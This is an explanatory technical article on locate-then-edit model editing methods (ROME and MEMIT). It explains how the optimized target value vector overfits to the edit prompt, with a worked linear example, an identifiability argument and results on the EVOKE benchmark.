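# Overfitting of the optimized target value vector to the edit prompt in locate-then-edit model editing

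## How locate-then-edit methods write a fact into a model

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing a particular fact in a language model by altering some of its weights (the numbers set in training) without retraining it. Models go out of date and make mistakes, and retraining a large one for every correction is too expensive. One family of methods, called *locate-then-edit*, first finds where in the network the model seems to recall facts, then computes a change to the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which handles thousands of facts at once. Much later work builds on these two methods and, as Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable Model Editing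 Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, has also kept their engineering choices.

Models edited with locate-then-edit methods give the new answer where they should, but they also tend to give it to questions about the same subject that call for a different answer. This is a form of overfitting, because the edit fits one sentence too closely. In ROME and MEMIT, the overfitting can begin before any weights change, during the search for a single internal vector.

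*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard example. A model completes "Microsoft was founded by" with "Bill Gates", and the edit should change the completion to "Steve Jobs". Microsoft is the subject *s*, being founded by someone is the relation *r*, Bill Gates is the old object *o* and Steve Jobs is the new object *o\**. The subject and relation together form the *edit prompt*, "Microsoft was founded by". The new fact is deliberately false because the model may already assign a high probability to a true correction, which would make the edit look easier than it is.

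### What the model computes at each token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The models in question are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers; GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in most of the ROME experiments, has 48. At every token position there is a running vector, the *hidden state*, and each layer adds two things to it:

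$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $i$ is the position, $l$ the layer, $a$ the contribution of attention and $m$ the contribution of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block). Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the hidden state after any layer is the starting vector plus all contributions so far. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a probability for each possible next token.

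Attention moves information between positions, and only forwards. The computation at "by" can draw on the hidden state at "Microsoft", but the computation at "Microsoft" has no access to "was founded by", because those words come later. The MLP block moves nothing between positions. It takes the hidden state at one token (after attention has added to it, and after some rescaling), call it $x$, and puts it through two matrices:

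$$k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,x), \qquad m = W k$$

The first matrix, $W_{fc}$, expands the vector, typically to four times the width of the hidden state (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). The function $\sigma$ then suppresses most of the negative entries. The second matrix, $W$, brings the result back to the original width. ROME and MEMIT change only this second matrix.

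### The second matrix as a store of keys and values

The idea that the MLP block acts as a memory goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treated each row of the first matrix as a key that detects a pattern in the text, and the corresponding row of the second as a value that favours certain next words. The block's output is then a sum of values, each weighted by how strongly its key responds. To check that keys detect patterns, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 training prefixes that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, one key responded to prefixes ending in a time range, and another to text about TV shows.

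The evidence for the values is weaker. In the lower layers, a value's top-ranked word almost never matched the word that followed its key's top example. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to about 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%), but most values still had no such simple interpretation.

ROME keeps the terms "key" and "value" but divides the block up differently. Its key is the whole vector $k$ that enters the second matrix, $W$, and its value is the whole output vector $Wk$. Any matrix can store a set of keys, the columns of $K$, with their corresponding values, the columns of $V$, if $W$ is chosen to minimize the squared error between $WK$ and $V$. This is called a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. It is a modelling assumption that training leaves $W$ in roughly this state. Nobody has access to the "original" keys and values, and the derivation of the edit assumes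 that $W$ is already the best fit to them.

### Why the edit goes in at the last token of the subject

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where ROME edits a model. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts it completed correctly and added noise to the subject's token vectors, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored internal states one at a time to see which raised that probability again. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

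The appendix to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* shows exceptions to these averages. In "Windows Media Player" the decisive token is "Windows", and in "Mitsubishi Electric" "Electric" hardly matters.

Tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. If facts are stored where tracing locates them, edits should work best there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, and that an edit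 at one layer can override what the others contribute.

The choice of token is better supported, and Hase and colleagues accept it. In the ROME experiments, which tested edits at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, editing at the last subject token in the middle layers gave the best results. These results are a good reason to edit there, whether or not the "locate" step is valid.

### ROME: find a key and a value, then change the matrix

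The first step produces two vectors. The *key vector* $k_*$ is the input to the second matrix at the last token of "Microsoft". This vector changes slightly with the text before the name, so ROME puts short generated texts, called *random prefixes*, in front of "Microsoft" and averages the resulting keys. The paper's main text mentions 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix mentions 20 of length 5 or 10. Without prefixes, the overall score on the ROME paper's benchmark fell modestly, from 89.2 to 86.1.

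The *target value vector* $v_*$ is what the edited layer should output for that key. ROME finds it by gradient descent, making small adjustments that each lower a loss. The main part of the loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to "Steve Jobs". No weights change during this search. At each step, ROME runs the model on the edit prompt with a trial vector in place of the MLP output at "Microsoft", then adjusts the vector based on what the rest of the network predicts. The search takes at most 20 steps.

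The second step rewrites the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T} k_*}$$

$W$ is the original second matrix at the chosen layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL) and $\hat W$ is the edited one. $C = KK^T$ summarizes which directions the keys of ordinary text occupy. The true keys are unknown, so ROME estimates $C$ from 100,000 key vectors collected on Wikipedia articles, up to a scale factor that cancels out. The superscript $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the denominator of $\Lambda$ is a single number. The numerator, $v_* - Wk_*$, is called the *shift*, $\delta$, and is the difference between the target value vector and the unedited matrix's output for the same key.

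The formula solves a constrained problem: keep the old keys as close as possible to their old values, subject to the hard requirement that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Multiplying out confirms that the requirement holds exactly:

$$\hat W k_* = W k_* + \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T} k_*}\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T} k_* = W k_* + (v_* - W k_*) = v_*$$

The same algebra gives the output for any other key $k$:

$$\hat W k = W k + \alpha(k)\,\delta, \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T} k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T} k_*}$$

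The edit can therefore only add a multiple $\alpha$ of one fixed vector, which is what "rank-one" means. This multiple equals 1 for $k_*$ and should be close to 1 when "Microsoft" appears in a new context. It should be close to 0 for keys that have little in common with Microsoft's. The factor $C^{-1}$ helps keep it small for those keys by reducing the weight of directions common in ordinary keys, so the edit has little effect on most other text.

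These steps depend little on the details of a transformer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies them to matrices inside Mamba, a different language-model architecture.

Researchers usually use two scores to check whether an edit worked. The *efficacy score* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the edit prompt. The *paraphrase score* is the same share on rewordings, such as "Who established Microsoft?" On CounterFact, the dataset of false facts released with ROME, the method raised GPT-2 XL's efficacy score from 22.2% to 100.0% and its paraphrase score from 24.7% to 96.4%. Both scores use only prompts for which *o\** is the right answer, so a model that produced "Steve Jobs" after any mention of Microsoft would score just as well.

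### MEMIT: the same idea over several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time, and repeating it thousands of times severely degrades the model. Meng and colleagues applied 10,000 edits to GPT-J from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. After editing with ROME, the model ranked the right answer first on 21.0% of the edit prompts. With MEMIT, it did so on 96.7% of the edit prompts and 89.7% of their paraphrases.

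MEMIT changes the second matrix in a run of neighbouring layers, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Its search takes place at the last of them, layer $L$, and adjusts the whole hidden state at the last subject token, where ROME adjusts only the MLP output. The result is a *target hidden state* $z = h^L + \delta$, which plays the role that $v_*$ plays in ROME. MEMIT then works upwards through the layers and asks each to supply part of the gap that remains. The new value for the key at layer $l$ is

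$$m^l = W^l k^l + \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

In GPT-J the divisor at layer 3 is 6, so the edit to layer 3 aims to close a sixth of the gap. MEMIT applies that edit and runs the model again, because the edit changes every later hidden state. The edit to layer 4 then aims to close a fifth of the remaining gap, layer 5 a quarter of what remains after that, and layer 8 all that is left. If every edit closed its full share, each layer would contribute a sixth of the total.

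In practice they fall somewhat short. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts the contrast, ROME imposes the new association as an equality, while MEMIT relaxes it to a least-squares fit in which new associations compete with old ones. The update at each layer is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of all the new facts, the columns of $R$ are the changes in output wanted for them, and $C_0$ is the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary text times a constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000. For a single fact with key $k$, this works out to a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the requested change, where $q = k^{T} C_0^{-1} k$. A larger $\lambda$ makes $q$ smaller, which protects old facts better and delivers less of the new one. Later layers make up some of the shortfall, because MEMIT measures the gap afresh each time, but no layer comes after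 the last one to correct its error.

### What the key decides and what the value decides

The key determines when and how strongly the edit takes effect, and the value determines what the rest of the network receives. ROME computes them separately. It computes the key from only the subject and the random prefixes, so the relation and the new object can enter the edit only through the value, $v_*$.

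Suppose someone gives the edited model the prompt "Microsoft was founded by". At "Microsoft", the key in the edited layer is close to $k_*$, so the MLP block adds a vector close to $v_*$ to the hidden state. The weights of the later layers are unchanged. At "by", attention in these layers draws on the altered hidden state at "Microsoft", and the model outputs "Steve Jobs".

The prompt "Microsoft was founded in the year" is identical to the previous prompt up to and including "Microsoft", so the key is the same and the edited layer outputs the same vector. The rest of the prompt comes later and doesn't affect that vector. Whether the model still answers with a year depends on how the unchanged later layers combine the vector with the rest of the prompt.

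For ROME, this one vector accounts for practically the whole edit, apart from small multiples of $\delta$ at other tokens whose keys partly resemble Microsoft's. MEMIT's edit can affect the output in slightly more ways because its changes begin several layers before $L$. Attention at later tokens can therefore draw on partly shifted states before layer $L$, which the search at layer $L$ did not take into account. Most of the effect should still come through the target hidden state, since the search optimized only that state.

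## What the optimization of the value vector asks for and what it leaves open

ROME chooses the target value vector by minimizing a loss with two terms. For the edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z\,[\,o^*\mid x_j+p\,]\;+\;\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot\mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot\mid p'\,]\big)$$

The trial vector $z$ replaces the MLP output at the last token of "Microsoft". $P_z$ denotes the model's probabilities with this replacement, and $P$ denotes those of the unedited model. The edit prompt is $p$, each $x_j$ is a random prefix, and $p'$ is the neutral prompt "Microsoft is a".

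The first term is the average negative log-probability of "Steve Jobs" over the prefixed edit prompts. It is about 3.9 when the probability is 2%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.02 at 98%, so it is large at the start and close to zero once the model gives the new answer a probability close to 100%.

The second is the *KL term*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new distribution $Q$ has moved from an old one $P$:

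$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows quickly when $Q$ gives a high probability to tokens that were unlikely under $P$. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* includes this term to control "essence drift", in which an edit to one property of a subject also changes what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.

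Apart from a small penalty on length, that is the whole objective. It includes no rewording of the edit prompt, and the only other text about Microsoft is the unfinished sentence "Microsoft is a".

MEMIT runs the same kind of search on the hidden state. Ye and colleagues write its loss with only the first term. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) gives a general formula for methods that edit several layers, with an added regularization term to prevent overfitting to the new fact. In both versions, only the edit prompt mentions the new object.

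### How the search runs

ROME's code searches for a shift $\delta$ to the original vector, starting from $\delta = 0$, so the first trial is the unedited model. At each step it adds the current $\delta$ to the MLP output at the last token of "Microsoft" in every prompt, including the neutral one, and computes the loss from the resulting probabilities. This differs slightly from the formula, which puts the same $z$ into every prompt, because the original output at "Microsoft" varies a little with the prefix. When the search ends, the code obtains $v_*$ by adding $\delta$ to the output it recorded for the edit prompt without a prefix.

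When the new object has more than one token, as "Steve Jobs" does, the code appends all but the last token to the prompt, scores each token given the ones before it, and averages the scores.

The optimization uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.5. Adam is a common variant of gradient descent that divides each coordinate's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the first update moves almost every coordinate by 0.5, whether its gradient is large or small. A hidden state in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates, so the first step has a length of about $0.5\times\sqrt{1600}=20$, even if a much smaller change would be enough to make the edit.

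The code computes the loss before each update and skips the update on the last of the 20 steps, so the vector changes at most 19 times. The search ends sooner if the total loss, including penalties, falls below 0.05. For a one-token object, this requires a geometric mean probability of at least 95% across the prefixed prompts. For a two-token object, it requires about 90% for the whole name. Both requirements are far stricter than the efficacy score.

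The appendix to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* gives these settings for both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, along with a KL weight $\lambda$ of 100 and a weight decay of 0.0015. With these settings, an edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one NVIDIA A6000 GPU. The code reads most of the values from a settings file for each model, so an experiment that reports results for "ROME" may have used different values.

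Weight decay usually means a penalty on squared length. The code uses a different formula, in which $v_0$ is the original output and $w$ is the weight of the penalty:

$$w\,\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert v_0\rVert^{2}}$$

The penalty is proportional to the length of the shift, not its square, so it pulls the shift towards zero with the same force regardless of its length. The force is weaker in layers whose unshifted outputs are longer.

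The code also limits the length of $\delta$ with a *clamp*, which the paper's account of the search leaves out. After each update, if $\delta$ is longer than a fixed multiple of the length of $v_0$, the code shrinks it to that limit and keeps its direction. For MEMIT on Llama-3.1-8B, Ye and colleagues used a multiple of 4, a learning rate of 0.5 and at most 25 steps. A multiple of 4 is a loose limit because $v_0 + \delta$ can be up to five times as long as $v_0$ if both vectors point the same way.

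### What each safeguard covers

The prefixes make the edit less dependent on context, because a shift that works in only one context would have a high average loss. But the average can still be low when the edit fails in one context. With 20 prompts, 19 of them at a loss of 0.01 and one at 0.8 (a probability of 45%), the mean is just under 0.05 and the search stops.

The prefixes never change the wording after the subject, so every prompt in the search ends in "Microsoft was founded by". CounterFact has several templates for each relation, but it uses one as the edit prompt and keeps two others for the paraphrase test. Holding those out makes the paraphrase score a fair test of generalization, but it also means that the loss does not distinguish the meaning of "was founded by" from those particular words.

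More prefixes would probably not help. In the ROME experiments, adding ten prefixes of 50 tokens each raised the overall score only from 89.2 to 89.3, and using 60 short prefixes instead of 20 left it at 89.2. These trials varied the prefixes used to compute the key, but the value search uses prefixes of the same kind.

The KL term tightly constrains the one prediction it covers. With the paper's weight of 100, the total loss can fall below 0.05 only if the divergence is below 0.0005. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of next words on the neutral prompt then can't have changed by more than about 1.6 percentage points. This bound isn't guaranteed if the search runs out of steps before the loss falls below 0.05, and a smaller weight would loosen it.

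In the code, the term constrains even less than the formula suggests. The formula compares the distributions after "Microsoft is a". The code runs the model on that prompt but takes the prediction at the last token of "Microsoft", where the shift is applied. The words "is a" come later and cannot affect that prediction, so the term restricts only which word may follow the bare name. A shift could leave this prediction almost unchanged and still alter what later tokens such as "by" take from the hidden state at "Microsoft", which is how the edit takes effect.

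One of the ROME paper's examples shows drift despite the KL term. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that Microsoft was the creator of *Sonic Drift 2*, a video game. The edited model wrote that Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. In other samples, it still treated *Sonic Drift 2* as a game. GPT-J, the larger model, generally preserved a subject's character better. These samples are hand-picked, so they show that drift happens but not how often.

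The clamp limits the length of the shift but not its direction, and two shifts of the same length can have quite different effects on the same question. A tight clamp limits the damage a badly chosen direction can do, but it shrinks the useful part of the shift in the same proportion.

### An example with three prompts

An invented example in three dimensions shows how these gaps can produce overfitting. Let the log-odds of the new object on each prompt be its starting value plus the part of the shift that lies along a fixed unit vector belonging to that prompt:

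$$\text{log-odds}_i(\delta)=\text{start}_i+u_i\cdot\delta$$

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 0 means 50%, +4 means 98% and −4 means 2%. This greatly simplifies a real model, where the effect of a shift is not linear, the vectors have thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows the directions in advance.

The three prompts are the edit prompt, a paraphrase such as "Who established Microsoft?", and a question on another relation, such as "Microsoft was founded in the year". Their unit vectors are

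$$a=(1,0,0),\qquad b=(0.5,\,0.866,\,0),\qquad c=(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$$

and the log-odds of "Steve Jobs" start at −4, −4 and −6. The edit should raise the first two and leave the third alone.

| Shift | Length | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Other relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −4 (2%) | −4 (2%) | −6 (0.2%) |
| (8, 0, 0) | 8 | +4 (98%) | 0 (50%) | +0.4 (60%) |
| (12, 0, 0) | 12 | +8 (99.97%) | +2 (88%) | +3.6 (97%) |
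| (8, 4.62, −10.67) | 14.1 | +4 (98%) | +4 (98%) | −6 (0.2%) |

The shortest shift that brings the edit prompt to +4 lies entirely along $a$, because any other component would add length without affecting that prompt. The shift succeeds on the edit prompt, but on the paraphrase "Steve Jobs" is only about as likely as not, and on the question about the year its probability has risen above one half.

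Pushing further in the same direction, to (12, 0, 0), helps the paraphrase but makes the other relation much worse. The paraphrase passes 50% only when the shift is longer than 8, but the other relation already passes 50% at a length of 7.5, so getting both right requires a different direction.

For example, the shift (8, 4.62, −10.67) gives all three prompts the log-odds they should have. Its second component supplies the log-odds the paraphrase lacks, and its third cancels the effect of the first on the other relation. But optimizing on the edit prompt alone doesn't favour this shift over the overfitted one, (8, 0, 0), because both give that prompt log-odds of +4. A penalty on length favours the overfitted shift, which has length 8, over the good one, which has length 14.1. A clamp on length at 10 would rule out the good shift and allow the overfitted one.

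Even without a penalty, plain gradient descent from zero also produces a shift only along $a$. The gradient of the loss on the edit prompt always points along $a$, so the second and third components stay at zero. The loss is lower at (12, 0, 0) than at (8, 0, 0), and it keeps falling as the shift grows, because a probability can approach 100% but never reach it. The stopping threshold, the step limit or one of the penalties therefore has to end the search.

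How much the KL term would help depends on the neutral prompt's unit vector. If that vector were the same as $c$, any rise in the log-odds on the other relation would also occur on the neutral prompt, and the KL term would penalize it. The shortest shift that meets both requirements is about (8, 0, −10.67). The log-odds on the other relation would then stay at −6, while the paraphrase would still be at 50%. If the neutral prompt's vector were (0, 1, 0) instead, the KL term would not penalize (8, 0, 0). It would penalize (8, 4.62, −10.67), because the component that helps the paraphrase also raises the log-odds of the new object on the neutral prompt.

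ROME's search does not reliably find the shortest shift. It uses Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately, so in 1,600 dimensions its path generally leaves the line of the gradient. This adds components to the shift that are hardly needed for the edit prompt, but nothing in the optimization moves them towards the values that a paraphrase or another relation would require. The example therefore shows how overfitting can arise from the objective. How often and how badly this happens depends on the directions inside real models.

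### The identifiability argument

Ye and colleagues make a more general argument, which does not depend on linearity or on ROME's particular penalties. It starts from the fact that a language model assigns probabilities to the next token after every possible beginning of a text, called a prefix (in the general sense, not one of ROME's random prefixes). Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

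If a prefix has zero probability under the data, meaning that no text in the data begins that way, the model's continuation of that prefix does not affect how well the model fits the data. Two models that agree on everything in the data have the same divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,P_\theta)$ between the data distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $P_\theta$, even if they continue the missing prefix in opposite ways. The fit determines the model's behaviour everywhere only if every finite prefix has nonzero probability under the data. Otherwise, the behaviour is *non-identifiable*, meaning that we cannot use the data to distinguish the candidate models.

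Ye and colleagues then treat the edit request as the data. The request is a sentence, "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs", and the goal of the edit is zero divergence from it. A question such as "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" is not in the request, so it has zero probability under this data. A model can therefore fit the edit perfectly and answer the question in any way.

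Many models can fit the edit, so other factors must determine which one it produces. Ye and colleagues call these factors *inductive bias*, a term they use broadly to cover the weights before the edit, the choice of layer and the details of the optimizer. They describe two rules that agree on the edit prompt and would both satisfy MEMIT's search. The intended rule changes the answer to a question about the founder of Microsoft, while the other gives "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft comes up.

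An edit request can even leave the meaning of the new object ambiguous. One CounterFact edit changes what the musician Frank Jakobsen plays to "pastoral". In Wikidata, the source of the fact, this means pastoral music, but the prompt doesn't specify this. After the edit with ROME, GPT-2 XL generated text about pastoral landscapes and pastoral novels, which fit the edit text just as well.

ROME's search uses some 20 prefixed versions of the edit prompt and one prediction on the neutral prompt, so it has slightly more data than the single sentence the argument assumes. But all the texts that mention the new object end in the same words, so the data still include no questions about other relations. The search also stops once the loss is below 0.05, before it reaches a perfect fit. This strengthens the argument, because every vector with a loss below the threshold counts as a solution, and more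 vectors meet the threshold than fit perfectly.

A weakness of the argument is that it applies equally to prompts on which edits succeed. The request does not include "Who established Microsoft?" either, and a perfect fit leaves the answer to it just as undetermined, yet ROME's edits nearly always succeed on such paraphrases. Non-identifiability means that good behaviour on unseen prompts is not guaranteed. It does not predict which unseen prompts will go wrong, or explain why the wrong answer is so often the new object.

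### Whether the unchanged layers settle the answer

A reasonable objection is that this argument considers every model that fits the edit, while ROME can reach very few of them. Only one vector at one site is free, and all the later layers keep their weights, so $\delta$ determines the answers to all prompts. Before the edit, the later layers turned the hidden state at "Microsoft" into a person after "was founded by" and into a year after "was founded in the year". Perhaps they produce "Steve Jobs" on the edit prompt only when the vector represents him as the founder, in which case the edited model would also behave correctly on other prompts. The high paraphrase score supports this to some extent, because the unchanged layers evidently carry the edit over to wordings that the optimization never used.

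Ye and colleagues partly account for the objection, since they count editing a single layer as an inductive bias that narrows the set of candidates. The disagreement is about how much this narrows the set.

The linear example has both a single free vector and fixed effects on each prompt, as the objection requires. Even so, every shift of the form $(8, y, z)$ gives the edit prompt exactly +4, so fitting the prompt fixes only one of the three numbers. In GPT-2 XL the shift has 1,600 numbers. If the effects were linear, 20 prefixed prompts with a one-token object would impose at most 20 conditions and leave at least 1,580 directions free. The real network is not linear, so this count holds only approximately and for small changes around a given solution.

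The KL term complicates the count. It compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so it can penalize changes in many directions at once. Requiring it to be exactly zero might leave very little freedom. But it is a penalty rather than a hard constraint, and it penalizes a change in the vector only to the extent that the change affects one particular prediction.

Many value vectors fit the edit, and at least some of them lead to different answers to other questions. Ye and colleagues ran MEMIT with a learning rate fifty times lower, at the same site and with the same later layers, and the resulting vectors fitted the edit about as well but overfitted less. Counting the directions that the edit prompt leaves free shows that many vectors fit, but it can't show that they behave differently on other questions, because the later layers could ignore all of those directions.

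Park and colleagues also locate a problem in this freedom. They point out that methods which carefully restrict the change to the weights can still disturb unrelated knowledge, because the key and value vectors themselves have so many degrees of freedom. Their own method, SUIT, restricts the shift to a plane spanned by two directions, $w_1$ for the new object and $w_2$ for the old one:

$$\delta'=(h^{T}w_2-h^{T}w_1)\,w_1+(h^{T}w_1-h^{T}w_2)\,w_2$$

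If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular, this swaps their amounts in the hidden state $h$ and leaves the length of $h$ unchanged. That rules out very long vectors, but the ambiguity remains because SUIT finds both directions by raising the probability of the new object given the edited subject and relation, and many pairs of directions could do that.

Unlike the identifiability argument, the objection explains why an edited model's errors should follow a pattern. The later layers respond to the new vector in ways they learned in training. In the linear example, the new object spreads to the other relation because $c$ lies close to $a$. If $c$ were orthogonal to $a$, the edit would not affect that relation, even without a safeguard.

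The unchanged layers could also make a good shift impossible. The good shift in the example exists only because the three prompts have sufficiently different unit vectors. If the other relation also had the vector (1, 0, 0), every shift that raised the edit prompt by 8 would raise the other relation by 8, and no choice of loss, learning rate or clamp could separate them. The result with the lower learning rate shows that the default search misses better vectors. But even a perfect fit to the edit prompt cannot show whether any single vector at the last subject token can produce the right answer to every question about the subject.

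## What counts as overfitting and how it is measured

Zhang and colleagues call overfitting in edited models *editing overfit*. They define a model as overfitted if the edit makes it more likely to give the new object in answer to questions that contain the subject or the relation, explicitly or implicitly, even when the correct answer is unrelated to the new object.

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An edit looks like an extreme case, since it trains on a single fact in a single wording. Earlier work on editing used the word in this sense, to mean that the new answer fails to appear on other wordings. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) fine-tuned one layer of a fact-checking model and found that its prediction changed on the edited example but not on paraphrases.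 They concluded that fine-tuning overfits to specific inputs. ROME's edits often have the opposite problem of producing the new answer too much.

One kind of error can fall while the other rises. A model that answered "Steve Jobs" to everything about Microsoft would show no overfitting in the older sense. A very weak edit would show little editing overfit because it barely changes the model, so a good overfitting score means little unless the edit also worked. For example, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J with a cap on how far any single weight could move. On questions about other properties of the subject, the edited model still preferred the correct answer to the new object 77% of the time, compared with 80% before the edit. But it preferred the new object to the old one on only 45% of paraphrases.

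### The EVOKE benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built the EVOKE benchmark to measure editing overfit. Its main split has 1,031 edits, all to false facts. Two recall tasks check whether the edit worked, and four overfit tasks check whether the new object appears where it shouldn't.

| Task | Microsoft example | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Who is the founder of Microsoft? | Steve Jobs |
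| Paraphrase | Who established Microsoft? | Steve Jobs |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | Reed College |
| Prefix distraction | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos |
| Same-subject test (EVOKE's "Subject Specificity") | When was Microsoft founded? | 1975 |
| Same-relation test (EVOKE's "Relation Specificity") | Who is the founder of Amazon? | Jeff Bezos |

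Many of the prompts are unfinished sentences. One edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia, and its same-subject prompt is "The profession of Spike Hughes is". The multi-hop question for the same edit is about a famous food from his home city, and the correct answer is cheesesteaks.

The same-subject test detects whether a model has linked the new object to the subject alone, and the same-relation test detects whether it has linked the new object to the relation alone. In these two tests and in prefix distraction, the correct answer is the same as before the edit. Multi-hop reasoning is harder because the edit changes the correct answer, and the model has to combine the new fact with a fact it learned before the edit.

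The benchmark has 10,310 same-relation questions and as many prefix-distraction questions, but only 822 multi-hop questions and 458 same-subject questions. The same-subject questions come from a different dataset, RippleEdits, and seem to have their own edits, since 1,031 and 458 add up to the benchmark's 1,489 edit requests. If so, the paraphrase score and the same-subject score describe different sets of edits. With 458 questions, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.6 percentage points, so small differences between methods on this test could be due to chance.

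### What the scores compare

For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$, EVOKE has three main measures. *Direct probability* (DP) is the probability of the new object, *correct-answer probability* (CAP) is the probability of the correct answer, and the *Editing Overfit Score* (EOS) is the share of questions on which the correct answer is more probable than the new object:

$$\text{DP}=P(o^*\mid q),\qquad \text{CAP}=P(a\mid q),\qquad \text{EOS}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[\,P(a\mid q)>P(o^*\mid q)\,]\big]$$

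The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions.

A higher Editing Overfit Score means less overfitting, despite the name. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as the share of cases in which the model favours the new object, but their formula counts the cases in which it favours the correct answer. Their results follow the formula, since unedited GPT-J, which has no edit to overfit to, scores 94.2% on multi-hop questions and the edited models score far lower. Ye and colleagues later avoid the confusion by reporting the *overfit rate*, the share of questions on which the new object is more probable than the correct answer. Apart from ties, this is 100% minus the Editing Overfit Score.

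Both scores compare only two candidate answers and don't check what the model would write. If "Steve Jobs" has a probability of 3% and "1975" has 2%, the question counts as overfitted, although the model would probably write something else. The average probabilities show whether this is a serious problem in practice.

A model can also score as overfitted because it doesn't know the answer to a question. Unedited GPT-J already prefers the new object on about 20% of same-subject questions, presumably because it doesn't know many of the answers. The overfit rate alone therefore overstates the harm done by an edit, which is the change from the unedited model.

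The recall tasks are similarly lenient, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one. On EVOKE, Llama-2-7B edited with ROME passes 93.6% of paraphrases. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) required the new object to be the most probable answer, and the same model and method passed 63.8%. The two experiments used different samples, but the stricter criterion probably explains much of the gap.

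### The first results

Zhang and colleagues first ran EVOKE in 2024 on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. On GPT-J, ROME was nearly perfect by the usual standards, with an efficacy of 99.9% and a paraphrase score of 99.3%, but the results on the overfit tasks were very different. Each cell below gives the direct probability, the correct-answer probability and the Editing Overfit Score, in per cent.

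| GPT-J, DP / CAP / EOS | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-subject | 0.6 / 7.0 / 80.4 | 54.2 / 1.8 / 6.8 | 33.5 / 2.9 / 17.7 |
| Multi-hop | 0.3 / 5.2 / 94.2 | 41.0 / 18.0 / 34.9 | 25.8 / 18.5 / 50.5 |
| Prefix distraction | 4.6 / 17.1 / 64.8 | 26.1 / 12.6 / 32.6 | 18.3 / 14.8 / 39.3 |
| Same-relation | 0.3 / 9.4 / 84.3 | 2.5 / 8.4 / 79.6 | 1.0 / 9.1 / 82.1 |

The most striking result is on the same-subject questions, where the correct answer was more probable than the new object on only 31 of 458 questions after the ROME edit. The new object had an average probability of 54%, so this result isn't an artefact of comparing two tiny probabilities.

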